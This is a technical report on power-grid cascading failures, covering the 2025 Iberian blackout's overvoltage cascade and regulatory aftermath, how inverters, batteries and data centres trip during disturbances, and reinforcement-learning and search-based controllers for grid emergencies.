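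Albustami and Taha (2026), in *The Iberian Blackout*, work out the size of the first steps from the panel's figures. The 500 MW fall in output removed

500 × tan(arccos 0.98) = 500 × 0.203 ≈ 100 MVAr

of absorption over 48 seconds. The Granada trip removed another 165 MVAr at once. That is more than twice what a 355 MW plant would absorb at a power factor of 0.98, so the trip did more harm than its size in megawatts suggests.

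After the Granada trip, the voltage at the nearby substation rose by about 6 kV, or roughly 1 kV for every 28 MVAr of absorption lost, including the effect of the lighter flow on the lines. If each further 1 kV rise trips plants that were absorbing a total of 14 MVAr, the first 6 kV removes 84 MVAr of absorption, which adds 3 kV, which removes another 42 MVAr, and so on. The cascade stops after a total rise of about 12 kV. If each 1 kV rise instead trips plants that were absorbing 56 MVAr, the first 6 kV leads to a further 12 kV, then 24 kV, and the cascade continues unless a control absorbs more reactive power in time.

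Real grids are less regular than this example, since the same loss raises the voltage by different amounts in different places. But the example shows how a grid can look secure at 418 kV and still be close to collapse, if many plants have relays set to disconnect them at slightly higher voltages.

### Why the operators couldn't hold the voltage down

Spain had shunt reactors that could have absorbed more reactive power. At 12:32, only about 58% of their capacity was connected, partly because operators had disconnected some of them during the oscillations. But operators had to choose and switch each reactor by hand, which the panel concluded was too slow for the final 38 seconds. On that timescale, only direct-current links, generators with dynamic control, and STATCOMs, which are electronic devices that supply or absorb reactive power within a fraction of a second, could have limited the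 voltage rise. Spain had one STATCOM, and its direct-current links that could help were in the north.

EPRI counts more than 100 manual switching actions affecting voltage on the morning of the blackout, including six on a single southern reactor within three hours. Software that checks the grid's security typically runs every 5 to 15 minutes, so after a burst of switching its latest results are out of date. Red Eléctrica (2025) maintains that its reactors worked correctly but could not replace the continuous voltage control that power stations were required to provide, because reactors can only be switched in fixed blocks.

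The panel found that several large generators reached the required level of reactive power less than 75% of the time. According to a Spanish government report quoted in Grid Strategies' *A review of reports on Spanish blackout causes and solutions*, some were producing reactive power when they should have been absorbing it. The rules were also weak. A plant complied if it met the requirement in 75% of the five-minute samples in each hour, so it could miss the target for 15 minutes an hour. The rules did not specify how quickly a plant had to respond, and there was no financial penalty for failing to respond.

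### Relays that disconnected plants too soon

Overvoltage relays protect a plant's insulation and electronics, and some of the disconnections may have been necessary, but many were not. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that at least ten trips in the cascade did not comply with the requirements. Some relays were set to trip at voltages below the permitted thresholds. Others tripped instantly, when a short delay would have let a brief spike pass, or measured the voltage away from the plant's connection to the grid.

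The last problem may explain Granada, where the relay acted although the 400 kV grid was at only 417.9 kV. The transformer there connects the grid to a local 220 kV network that collects power from several plants. A mechanism adjusts the transformer's ratio in steps when the voltage changes. Suppose the ratio gives 230 kV on the local side while the grid is at 395 kV. If the grid then rises to 418 kV before the mechanism moves, the local network reaches about 243 kV, which is 11% above its nominal voltage, while the grid is only 4.5% above its own. Red Eléctrica infers that something like this happened and blames the plant's owner. EPRI points out that the voltage in some places rose by more than 15 kV in 30 seconds, which may have been too fast for the mechanism to follow.

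Even with correct relay settings, plants could disconnect at or just above Spain's 435 kV limit, because they had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. That left a margin of zero to 5 kV. The 420 kV limit used in most of Europe would have left 15 to 20 kV.

The high voltage in Spain did not count as a violation on the official scale for classifying grid incidents. To count, the voltage must stay above 1.1 times nominal for more than 30 seconds, and it stayed there for only 16 seconds before the collapse, according to the chapter reproduced in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal* (2026).

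### Load shedding against the wrong problem

As power plants disconnected, the frequency fell and the under-frequency relays acted. At 49.5 Hz they disconnected about 2,000 MW of pumps, which pumped-storage plants use to move water uphill, and at 49.3 Hz they disconnected another 588 MW. They began disconnecting customers at 49 Hz. The panel found that the disconnection scheme met its requirements in both countries.

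Disconnecting customers eased the shortage of generation but made the overvoltage worse, partly because the pumps and factories had been absorbing reactive power. Red Eléctrica reports that load shedding spread the high voltage to the northern half of the country, where more plants tripped. Their loss lowered the frequency again and triggered further shedding. Distribution companies supplied few records of what they had shed and when, so it is hard to say how much shedding contributed. The peninsula was already losing synchronism when shedding began, so shedding did not start the collapse.

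The direct-current link caused a similar conflict. Operators had set it to export a constant 1,000 MW as one of the measures against the oscillations. Nothing switched the link back when the emergency changed, so it kept sending power to France while Spain was running out of it.

The panel found in simulations that Spain and Portugal would have lost synchronism even with much more inertia, as UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* notes. After the blackout, some commentators had argued that the added inertia of heavier rotors would have saved the grid by slowing the fall in frequency.

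### What faster action could have fixed

Switching the reactors automatically is the clearest way that speed alone could have improved the response. The voltage rose for 57 seconds before the Granada trip, and another 19 seconds passed before the trips in Badajoz. A circuit breaker closes in a fraction of a second, so a local controller could have waited several seconds to confirm that the rise was real and still connected a reactor in time. France switches about half of its reactors and capacitors automatically. According to EPRI, automatic controls in Sweden switched 35 such devices in quick succession after a seven-second fault in 2022 and helped prevent a collapse.

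The panel's simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. The share that the idle reactors could have supplied depends on where they were, because a reactor near Madrid does little for Granada. *The Race between Protection and Control* (2026) calculates how much fast reserve a grid needs at each location and how quickly that reserve must respond.

Starting more power stations required an earlier decision. After the oscillations, Red Eléctrica asked a gas-fired plant in Andalusia to start, which would take an hour and a half. To have it running by 12:32, the operators would have had to order it by about 11:02, an hour before the first large oscillation, in response to the voltage swings that began at 10:30. EPRI asks why nobody called on hydroelectric plants, which start much faster. It also describes recordings in which the operators discussed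 the shortage of voltage control in the south and cited the market's dispatch order as an obstacle to getting more. If they believed they needed a market reason to start a plant, faster software would not have helped.

Other failures had nothing to do with speed. The solar plants' inverters were physically capable of controlling voltage, but no order at 12:32 could have made them do it, because neither the plants' settings nor the rules provided for it. Nobody could have corrected dozens of relay settings or installed a STATCOM in Andalusia during the event. Faster load shedding would probably have done harm by removing reactive absorption sooner.

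### Recommendations and new rules

The panel made more than 20 recommendations. Generators should control voltage dynamically wherever possible, and system operators should switch reactors automatically and see their remaining reactive reserves in real time. Spain should keep its 400 kV grid between 380 and 420 kV. Plants should change their output more gradually, and grid companies should check that relay settings match the requirements. Small solar installations should stay connected during brief periods of high voltage. The panel also recommended defence plans that respond to fast voltage rises, and load shedding that avoids disconnecting local generation. These recommendations are voluntary, and the panel has no role in monitoring them.

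Spain changed its main voltage-control rule, P.O. 7.4, in June 2025. The new version lets renewable plants, batteries and large customers control voltage, and they earn more if they follow instructions in real time. Red Eléctrica reported the first authorisation tests of renewable plants in October 2025. By May 2026, according to pv magazine, 14.5 GW of capacity was offering the service, including 6 GW of renewables.

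Until enough plants could do this, Red Eléctrica ran the grid more cautiously to strengthen voltage control. This cost €711 million up to April 2026, and better rules might have provided the same margins for less.

### The dispute over responsibility

Red Eléctrica, the system operator, blames the power plants. It says that conventional plants failed to absorb the reactive power they were required to, and that several renewable plants disconnected while the grid's voltage was within limits. The utilities reject this and say Red Eléctrica had scheduled too few plants that could control voltage.

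Red Eléctrica's report counts a series of failures up to "N-12" to show that the event went far beyond the N-1 rule. The count is not very convincing, because many of the items are plants that tripped on the same rising voltage. The calculations that morning had found the grid secure against any single loss. But standard checks of this kind leave out the voltages at which relays inside the plants will trip, as Albustami and Taha point out, so they could not have shown that one loss would lead to the next.

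Redeia, Red Eléctrica's parent company, also argues that nobody could have predicted the blackout. The exact sequence was new, but transformers had tripped on high voltage that same morning. In April 2026, Balkan Green Energy News reported that another ENTSO-E panel had found that overvoltage also caused a blackout in North Macedonia.

The expert panel had no mandate to assign liability and left that to national authorities. In Spain, the energy and competition regulator, CNMC, opened proceedings against Red Eléctrica and several power companies in April 2026. Two months later, Economía Digital's *El relevo de Cani Fernández en la CNMC deja en el aire* (2026) put the possible fines at €558 million. CNMC has separately criticised how Red Eléctrica coordinated the restoration of supply, which took up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. It warned that nobody had ever fully tested the restoration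 process (González, 2026, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*).

The first fines will be much smaller than the total. Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026) reported that the CNMC was preparing to propose fines for minor infringements in early December 2026, with a ceiling of €600,000. Only three cases involve very serious infringements, and the companies concerned include Redeia and Iberdrola, according to El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026). Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026) reported in October that the regulator expected to close about 50 cases in March 2027 and had left Red Eléctrica's until last.

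## How small generators, batteries and large loads behave during a cascade

A distributed energy resource (DER) is a small generator, battery or controllable load connected to the local distribution network. One rooftop solar system makes no difference to a national grid, but a country may have hundreds of thousands with the same settings. Most DERs connect through inverters, which follow rules stored in them by the manufacturer or installer. An inverter reacts to a disturbance within thousandths of a second, usually before an instruction could arrive from a control room.

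### From measurement to trip

An inverter samples the voltage at its terminals thousands of times a second. It calculates the size of the voltage, and software called a phase-locked loop estimates the timing and frequency of the voltage wave. In normal conditions, the inverter uses this timing to feed in current in step with the grid.

*DER Inverter Control Fault Ride Through Model in Accordance with IEEE 1547-2018* describes the usual logic an inverter follows when the voltage leaves its normal range. The control filters the measured voltage, tracks how long it stays within a given band, and opens the breaker when the time allowed for that band runs out. The allowed time is shorter when the voltage is further from normal.

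Staying connected through such a disturbance is called ride-through. The inverter may keep feeding in current, or it may stop but stay synchronised and ready to resume, which is called momentary cessation. If it trips instead, it typically stays off for about five minutes, even if the grid recovers in a tenth of a second.

IEEE 1547-2018, the main North American standard for connecting DERs, defines three categories of ride-through. NERC (2023) advises regulators to choose Category II or III because too many Category I units would trip during ordinary transmission faults. The table gives the default time after which a unit must trip.

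| Condition | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|
| Very high voltage | Above 120% of normal: 0.16 s | Above 120%: 0.16 s |
| High voltage | Above 110%: 2 s | Above 110%: 13 s |
| Low voltage | Below 70%: 10 s | Below 88%: 21 s |
| Very low voltage | Below 45%: 0.16 s | Below 50%: 2 s |
| High frequency | Above 61.2 Hz: 300 s; above 62.0 Hz: 0.16 s | Same |
| Low frequency | Below 58.5 Hz: 300 s; below 56.5 Hz: 0.16 s | Same |

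If a stuck breaker lets a short circuit cut the local voltage to 40% of normal for 0.3 seconds, a Category II unit must trip after 0.16 seconds. A Category III unit stays connected and must restore at least 80% of its earlier current within 0.4 seconds of the voltage returning to normal.

Units must also tolerate frequency changes of up to 2 Hz a second in Category II and 3 Hz a second in Category III. In Britain in August 2019, some small generators tripped when frequency was changing at only about 0.125 Hz a second.

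Transmission companies want DERs to stay connected for as long as possible, but distribution companies often want them to trip quickly, because a solar system that keeps feeding a disconnected line could injure someone repairing it. The standard therefore allows a range of settings. It has no legal force until a state regulator or utility adopts it. NERC also warns that older equipment, which may trip where a new unit would ride through, will probably stay in use for decades.

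Great Britain still applies a version of *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/631* (2016). It requires even small generators to be able to run indefinitely between 49 and 51 Hz, for at least 90 minutes down to 47.5 Hz and for 20 seconds down to 47 Hz. Only larger units have to stay connected through short circuits. For wind and solar plants, this can mean withstanding a voltage of 5% to 15% of normal for 0.14 to 0.25 seconds.

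The European Commission's draft *Network code on requirements for grid connection of generators* (2026), which would replace the EU's current code, would extend ride-through requirements for both low and high voltage to the smallest class of generators, including rooftop solar and cars that can feed power back to the grid. The high-voltage requirement follows a recommendation made after the Iberian blackout. Giner Folqués, in *Wind & Solar Track*, expects the code to enter into force by the end of 2026 or early 2027. Most of the new requirements would apply only two years after that, and existing units could keep their old capabilities until their owners replaced or substantially modernised them.

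### Following the grid or forming it

According to FERC's *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026), most inverters at generators and batteries are grid-following, which means they measure the grid's voltage wave and inject current to match it. This works well when other machines keep the wave steady, but a grid-following inverter may measure a distorted wave incorrectly and has nothing to follow if the wave disappears.

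A grid-forming inverter produces its own voltage wave, and its current depends on the difference between that wave and the grid's. Its power follows the same Pmax × sin δ law as a conventional generator's, with Pmax = E × V ÷ X. E is the inverter's voltage, V is the grid's, X is the reactance (opposition to alternating current) between them, and δ is the angle by which the inverter's wave leads the grid's.

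If E and V equal 1 and X equals 0.3, as fractions of the inverter's rating, δ is 8.6 degrees at half output. If a large power station then trips and the grid's wave suddenly falls back by 10 degrees, δ becomes 18.6 degrees and the inverter's output jumps to 106% of its rating. The inverter slows the disturbance from the first instant, as a heavy rotor does, because it doesn't need to measure frequency first.

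The inverter needs a source for the extra energy, such as a battery, since a solar plant already at full output has none to spare. It also has to limit its current to protect its electronics. A shift of 20 degrees would require 160% of rated power, but many inverters can carry only slightly more than their rated current. Once an inverter reaches that limit, it no longer behaves like a generator.

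European rule-makers plan to require grid-forming capability in new storage and renewable plants above 1 MW, according to a pv magazine (2025) report on ENTSO-E's technical proposals. The European Commission's draft introduces the requirement in stages on distribution networks, where a grid-forming unit could accidentally keep a disconnected street energised and could conflict with the relays that protect local lines.

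### Germany's 50.2 Hz problem

Until 2011, solar systems on Germany's low-voltage networks had to disconnect when frequency reached 50.2 Hz. This was harmless when there were few of them. But *Grid-related ancillary services*, a page from the German economy ministry (BMWi), reports that by 2011 about 9 GW could have shut off at once on a sunny day. The reserves of the whole continental European grid could cover 3 GW. If a surplus of 2 GW had pushed frequency up to 50.2 Hz, losing 9 GW of solar would have turned it into a shortage of 7 GW.

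Other countries had similar rules. In its *Assessment of the System security with respect to disconnection rules*, ENTSO-E (2012) estimated that about 35 GW of small generation in continental Europe had unsuitable high-frequency settings by the end of 2010, mainly in Germany and Italy. The problem did not show up in everyday operation because frequency rarely moved 0.2 Hz from normal.

The remedy was to stop the units from disconnecting all at once. *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011), from the German grid-technology forum FNN, set out a plan in which about a third of the affected capacity would reduce its output gradually as frequency rose. The rest would still disconnect abruptly, but at different frequencies for different inverter types.

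Both methods make the step much smaller. If the cut-offs for 9 GW of generation are spread evenly between 50.2 and 51.5 Hz, a rise of 0.1 Hz within that range disconnects about 0.7 GW. If all 9 GW instead reduces output by 40% for each hertz above 50.2 Hz, a rate that European rules allow, a rise to 50.5 Hz removes about 1.1 GW, which the units restore as frequency falls.

Changing the settings was slow. FNN counted about 315,000 systems above 10 kW, and technicians would have to visit most of them because remote access was rare. The plan exempted small rooftop systems and called for 8,500 to 11,000 conversions a month over three years, at a cost of €65 million to €175 million. pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200,000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (2014) reported delays because so many network companies, owners, installers and manufacturers were involved. pv Europe's *Fact check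 no increased blackout risk when sun out* says that all systems above 10 kW have since been converted.

During that work, a study for the ministry found that wind, biomass and other plants with a total capacity of 27 GW would disconnect if the frequency fell to 49.5 Hz, when the grid would already be short of power. The government then extended the retrofit to about 21,000 more facilities.

### The Blue Cut fire

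Inverters can also trip together because they make the same measurement error, as happened at large solar plants in California on 16 August 2016. That day, the Blue Cut fire caused 15 short circuits on transmission lines east of Los Angeles. At 11:45, relays cleared one of these in about 0.04 seconds, as intended. Solar output still fell by 1,178 MW, although no plant had lost its connection to the grid.

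NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) attributes about 700 MW of the lost solar generation to a false frequency reading. The inverters calculated a frequency below 57 Hz and tripped within 10 milliseconds, although the true frequency never fell below 59.867 Hz.

A short circuit shifts the timing of the voltage wave, and a very fast measurement can mistake that shift for a change in frequency. If the wave slips back by an angle Δθ, in degrees, during a measurement lasting T seconds, then

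apparent change in frequency = −Δθ ÷ (360 × T).

A phase slip of 11 degrees measured over 0.01 seconds looks like a frequency drop of about 3 Hz, from 60 Hz to 57. Measured over 0.1 seconds, it looks like a drop of only 0.3 Hz.

Momentary cessation accounted for about another 450 MW of lost output. These inverters stopped feeding in current when the voltage fell below 90% of normal, then took about two minutes to return to full output. A further 100 MW tripped on overcurrent for reasons the manufacturers had not yet found.

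The false trips resulted partly from a misunderstanding of the rules. NERC's standard listed "instantaneous trip" for 57 Hz and below, which meant that a generator was allowed to disconnect at those frequencies, but manufacturers thought it was required to. The manufacturer of the affected inverters agreed to make them wait five seconds before tripping on low frequency, which is long enough for a distorted wave to settle.

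Momentary cessation was harder to fix. One manufacturer said about 40% of its installed inverters would need major modification or replacement to keep supplying current at low voltage, and some other manufacturers had gone out of business. The problem has returned. WECC's *Inverter-Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection* lists losses of 1,046, 532 and 698 MW in spring 2024, all after faults that relays had cleared normally.

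The local utility found no noticeable loss of small distributed energy resources in the 2016 event, but faults can still cut them off. In 2021, faults in California cut off a significant amount of distributed solar and more than 100 large plants, according to pv magazine USA's *Solar inverter reactions to forest fires analyzed* (2022).

### Data centres that leave together

Large loads can disconnect from the grid in the same way. A data centre has an uninterruptible power supply, which is a bank of batteries that takes over when the grid voltage dips, and diesel generators for longer failures. Switching to backup power is sensible for one building, but when dozens switch at once, the grid loses as much demand as a city uses.

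On 10 July 2024, a surge arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia. The line's automatic equipment tried several times to restore it, causing six short voltage dips in 82 seconds. Many of the data centres' power supplies counted the dips and, after three within a minute, switched to backup power and stayed there. About 1,500 MW of demand left the grid, although no utility had disconnected any of it. Frequency rose only slightly, to about 60.05 Hz, but voltage rose to about 107% of normal, and operators had to switch off capacitor banks to lower it. Staff then had to reconnect the data centres by hand.

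The grid lost as much demand as a big power station supplies. That might have helped frequency during a shortage of generation, but it would have made an overvoltage cascade like Spain's worse.

NERC had analysed many such events since 2022 and found that planning studies had not predicted them. It scheduled a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind, for 4 May 2026. The draft alert in NERC's *Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026) papers sets out seven actions for grid companies, including collecting the settings at which data centres disconnect and reconnect, studying stability every year, testing each site before it enters service, installing fault recorders and setting up direct communication with the sites.

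Companies had to report on their progress by 3 August, but the actions themselves are not mandatory. NERC also had no authority over most data centre owners, though it was drafting rules to register them. The draft calls for grid companies to make sure that data centres do not lose their supply because of normally cleared faults, but it excludes load reductions that the customer initiates, like those in Virginia. It calls for planners to include these reductions in their studies and to work with customers on better ride-through "where possible".

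### Load shedding on a sunny day

When load shedding disconnects a feeder, a distribution line that serves a few thousand customers, the solar panels on it go too, so the relief is

relief = demand on the feeder − generation on the feeder.

If five feeders each serve 10 MW of demand and have 0, 4, 8, 12 and 15 MW of solar output at noon, disconnecting them relieves the grid by 10, 6, 2, −2 and −5 MW. The total relief is 11 MW, although the scheme's designers may have counted on 50 MW. If the relays left the two exporting feeders connected, the relief would be 18 MW and fewer customers would lose power.

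A relay that measures the direction of power flow can automatically shed a feeder or leave it connected. Its setting should change through the day, because a feeder may be useful to shed only after sunset. Disconnecting individual customers' demand through smart meters while leaving their solar panels running is more precise, but it needs equipment that can act within a few tenths of a second.

ENTSO-E's *System Defence Plan* (2022), a draft study, tests Europe's load shedding together with generators that disconnect in violation of the rules. It treats the continent as a single point, which is reasonable for studying frequency but leaves out local voltages and feeders.

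### What system operators can see

Control room operators normally see the net flow into a distribution network. If customers are using 300 MW and rooftop solar is supplying 250 MW of it, the screen shows 50 MW. When the solar trips, the operators see demand jump by 250 MW with no obvious cause. Even large solar plants can be hard to monitor. Southern California Edison sampled its solar output about every four seconds in 2016, so its data did not show inverters that stopped and recovered between samples.

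In February 2026, FERC approved new data standards for North America. MOD-032-2 requires distribution companies and others to supply data for modelling DERs, and MOD-033-3 requires planners to compare their models with the grid's actual behaviour at least every 24 months. IRO-010-6 and TOP-003-8 add data on inverters to the information that grid operators must request.

These standards should improve studies done before an event more than operators' awareness during one. They mostly treat DERs in aggregate, and a good model of a region's solar panels does not show how many are running at a given moment. The definition of DERs that FERC approved covers generators and storage but leaves out flexible demand, so a thousand remotely controlled water heaters would not count.

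### The path of a command

A virtual power plant is a group of DERs that one operator or company directs together. To use one in an emergency, a system operator has to send a request through the company's servers to thousands of devices. The table shows the delays as a command passes through an automated system. Delays without a stated basis are rough engineering estimates.

| Step | Delay |
|---|---|
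| Measurement reaches the system operator | About 4 s (the sampling rate in Southern California in 2016) |
| Software calculates the need and sends a request | 2 to 4 s; minutes if people do it by telephone |
| Company's servers divide the request among devices | About 1 s |
| Message reaches the device | Under 1 s over an open connection; up to 10 minutes if the device checks for messages at intervals |
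| Device changes its output | Under 1 s for many batteries; IEEE 1547 allows up to 30 s to carry out a power limit |
| Confirmation returns | A few seconds to 5 minutes |

Batteries respond about 8 seconds after the disturbance on the fast path, but can take more than 10 minutes on the slow one. Under California's guide to IEEE 2030.5, an internet protocol for distributed energy resources, devices that collect instructions directly from a utility do so every ten minutes by default and report back every five. European rules require small generators to stop output within five seconds of receiving an instruction, but that limit doesn't cover the time the instruction takes to arrive.

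A device that loses communication continues to apply its local settings for voltage and frequency. How it handles its last command depends on its design. Under the California guide, it finishes any scheduled event and then returns to its default settings. This keeps it from following an old command indefinitely, but it can create a new disturbance. If 200 MW of batteries received the same 15-minute command and then lost contact, all 200 MW could stop at the same moment. Randomizing the end times would spread out the change.

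Communication is also most likely to fail when it is most needed. A home battery may keep a house supplied during a blackout while the mobile mast or internet exchange that connects the battery to the company has lost power.

### What has to be decided locally

A command that takes 8 seconds is too slow for faults that trip inverters in a few hundredths of a second, so ride-through, grid-forming control and the first response to frequency and voltage have to run in the device. Virtual power plants can still sell such a response. When a 748 MW coal unit tripped in Queensland in October 2019 and frequency fell to 49.61 Hz, home batteries in a South Australian virtual power plant detected the drop themselves and injected power. The company had enrolled and configured them beforehand.

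Central direction is realistic when a grid has minutes left. In Texas in February 2021, batteries with charge remaining could have responded to an order while operators waited for load shedding to take effect. In Spain, 27 seconds passed between the Granada trip and the collapse. A fast command could have reached local inverters in that time, but only if someone had already worked out what to send and the inverters could absorb more reactive power. In Wyoming, the separated area collapsed within 6 seconds, so even a fast command would have been too slow. A learned controller on a central server is subject to the same delays, however quickly it chooses an action.

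A central system can do more before an event than during one. It can keep some charge in batteries ahead of a storm, or change local settings to suit the day's conditions. Remote updates could have spared German technicians hundreds of thousands of site visits. But a faulty update could give every inverter in a country the wrong threshold overnight, so a company should try new settings on a small share of its devices and check the settings each one has stored before changing the rest.

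## How a learned controller chooses an emergency action

Software that controls distributed energy resources or transmission equipment in an emergency may have thousands of possible actions and less than a second to choose one. Engineers can write the rule for choosing, or have a computer develop one by trial and error on a simulated grid, which is called reinforcement learning. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to open power lines during a cascading failure, steady generators after a short circuit and adjust the voltage on local networks.

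### Learning from simulated faults

A learned controller receives a state, a set of measurements such as frequency, voltages, the loading of each line and the positions of circuit breakers. It then takes an action, such as disconnecting a block of customers, opening a line, or changing the output of a battery or inverter. The rule that turns a state into an action is called the policy. In most recent work the policy is a neural network, a long formula with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers.

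After each action, the simulator calculates a reward, a number that is higher for better results. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the expected total,

J = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …],

where r₁ is the reward after the first action, r₂ the reward after the second, and so on. E is the average over many simulated faults. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. A simple reward that penalises lost load and broken limits would be

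r = −(percentage of demand lost) − 5 × (lines and substations outside their limits) − 0.1 × (control actions taken).

Suppose one line is overloaded, and shedding 2% of demand would relieve it. Shedding gives a reward of −2.1. Doing nothing gives −5, with a 50% chance that the line then trips and the grid loses 20% of demand. If γ is 1 and nothing else goes wrong, doing nothing has an expected total of −5 − 0.5 × 20 = −15, so training favours shedding. But the choice depends on the designers' weights as well as on the physics. If the overload penalty were 1 and the chance of a trip were 5%, doing nothing would score −2, slightly better than shedding.

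Training usually starts with a policy that acts more or less at random. The computer simulates a fault, runs the policy until the emergency ends and adds up the rewards. It then makes the actions that led to that total more likely if the total is higher than expected and less likely if it is lower. A second network, the critic, estimates the expected total. A common method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), limits the size of each adjustment, often to 20%. For example, if the old policy opened a certain line with a probability of 10%, raising that probability above 12% in the same update brings no further gain.

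Training can take hours, but using the policy takes only one pass through the formula. *Real-Time Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems Using Influence Graph* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy trained for a standard test grid with 118 buses, the junctions where lines, generators and customers connect. The policy receives the status and loading of 186 lines and scores 187 possible actions. It has two hidden layers of 256 units each, so one pass takes about 209,000 multiplications, which an ordinary processor can finish in well under a millisecond.

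### Stored tables, optimisation and learned policies

A pre-computed table, like the one at the Jim Bridger coal plant, is just as fast as a learned policy and much easier to check, because an engineer can look up each entry. But a table can't cover every state of a large grid. If each of 186 lines can be in or out of service, there are about 10⁵⁶ combinations, before counting different power flows. A learned policy outputs an action for all of them, but that action may be bad if the state is unlike those in training, and the output may not show this.

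Optimisation during the event uses equations that describe the grid. The program takes the grid's current state, a list of limits and a cost for each action, and searches for the combination of actions with the lowest total cost that respects the limits. It needs no training, and an engineer can read the limits and costs. But the full equations for an alternating-current grid are hard to solve quickly, especially when some choices involve switches that can only be open or closed. Programs therefore often use simplified equations, which can misrepresent the real grid.

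Since 2019, entrants in the L2RPN contests ("Learning to Run a Power Network") have written programs that operate a simulated transmission grid through changing weather, maintenance and line failures, which allows a direct comparison of their methods. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) credits the first winners with several ideas that later entrants adopted. The winners removed duplicates from the list of possible actions, trained on easy tasks before hard ones, and let the controller intervene only when a line's load passed a warning level.

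*A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry to the 2026 contest that mostly searches for actions instead of relying on a learned policy. The controller takes candidate actions from a library of 907 substation arrangements and from an optimiser that adjusts generators, renewable output and storage. It simulates the candidates ten minutes ahead and picks the one with the best predicted result. On a 118-bus grid, it completed 189 of 208 week-long test scenarios without a collapse. It made 99% of its decisions in less than 0.77 seconds, and the slowest took 10.2 seconds.

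In a separate set of 764 scenarios, the full controller completed 706, while doing nothing completed 152. An existing optimiser on its own completed only 70, mostly because its requests left generators unable to balance the grid within their own limits. The same optimiser helped the full controller, which simulated its proposals before using them. Without the optimiser, the controller completed 631 scenarios.

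Krame Kadurha and colleagues also tried learned components in earlier versions. A network that proposed extra actions brought no detectable gain, and a policy that chose actions directly performed worse after training than before. They note that these results apply to the models they tested, not to learned control in general. Still, the results suggest that a learned policy has to compete with a good search whenever a few seconds are available, and that its speed is a clear advantage only when there is less time.

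Learned policies are also the hardest of the three to check. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) notes that they can do well on such benchmarks, but that operators also need to be able to audit their recommendations. Utilities have been cautious about much simpler tools. By 2021, the US laboratory PNNL had a project on emergency control by reinforcement learning, called HADREC. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) reports that control room staff require any new tool to be accurate, available around the clock and easy to override by hand when it malfunctions.

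### Opening lines to stop a cascade

Disconnecting a healthy line can sometimes stop a cascade. Power divides among all the available paths, so disconnecting a line on one path can reduce the flow on an overloaded line further along it. Choosing the right line is difficult, and disconnecting the wrong one makes the overload worse.

Zhou and colleagues started from an influence graph, a map of which line failures tend to follow which others. They extended it so that the controller considers every line lost so far and the loading of the remaining lines. At each stage of the cascade, the controller can open one line or do nothing. In the simulator, an overloaded line then trips with a probability that rises with its loading. The probability is 40% at 120% of the line's limit and 100% at 150% or more.

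A random policy would open lines needlessly, so Zhou and colleagues first trained their policy to favour doing nothing in every state. They left some chance of other actions to allow exploration. They also removed lines already out of service from the list of actions. Both changes made learning faster. They then ran 1,000 random cascades on a 14-bus grid and 1,000 on the 118-bus grid, with and without the controller. On the larger grid, the controller clearly reduced the number of cascade stages and failed lines, but reduced load shedding only slightly.

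The reward explains the small effect on customers. Leaving out the terms for invalid calculations and for the controller's own actions, it is approximately

r = −1 (if the cascade continues) − number of new line failures − share of the remaining load lost.

This formula assigns a penalty of 1 for losing every customer, about the same as for losing a single line. Two failed lines with no lost load therefore score worse than one failed line with 60% of the load lost. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the formula gives load less weight than the other terms.

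Their controller also has plenty of time, because the stages of a cascade were typically 10 to 20 minutes apart in the historical records they cite. That spacing resembles the early part of the 2003 Ohio failure, but not the 2025 Wyoming collapse, in which relays tripped 14 lines in less than a second. In ten minutes, a program could simulate many alternatives, and an operator could review the result.

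Sami, Biswas and Naeini (2026), in *Adaptive Line Switching for Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems*, gave the policy information about how the grid is connected. In their graph version, the neural network combines each line's measurements with those of neighbouring lines before it scores the actions. They simulated 500 cascades on each of three test grids, each starting with two random line failures, and used 400 for training and 100 for testing. The table shows average results for the best controller, the graph version with PPO. The lines lost include those the controller opened.

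| Test grid | Lines in the grid | Lines lost, no action | Lines lost, graph PPO | Reduction in lost load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39-bus | 46 | 19.2 | 16.2 | 28% |
| 57-bus | 80 | 26.3 | 20.9 | 25% |
| 118-bus | 186 | 102.3 | 87.4 | 5% |

Even with the best controller, the cascades remained severe, and the benefit to customers nearly disappeared on the largest grid. On that grid, the other five learned controllers did worse than no action, losing between 104 and 116 lines on average. PPO without the graph lost 104, so the information about connections made a large difference. An operator could not have told from the method alone which of the six would help.

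Sami and colleagues also tested random switching and a simple rule that opened the line with the least effect on the others. Both made the cascades worse on all three grids. These are weak baselines, and neither this experiment nor the one by Zhou and colleagues compared the learned policy with an optimiser that simulates its choices. Training the best controller took about an hour or less on the smaller grids and 10.3 hours on the largest. Neither group reports how long a decision takes, although the calculation itself should be fast.

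Sami and colleagues' simulator uses a simplified power-flow calculation that leaves out voltage and reactive power. It can represent a cascade of overloaded lines, like the one in Ohio before 16:05, but not a voltage-driven cascade like Spain's.

### Controlling storage and inverters

A learned policy's speed is more valuable in the first seconds after a short circuit, when generators may fall out of step. In *Federated Physics-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Stability Control in Smart Grids*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) simulated a 39-bus grid with fast energy storage at each of its ten generators. Each generator has its own policy, which sets how much power the storage absorbs or supplies. The policy receives five numbers: the generator's frequency and angle, its own last command, and the frequencies of the two generators most strongly connected to it. No central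 computer is involved after training.

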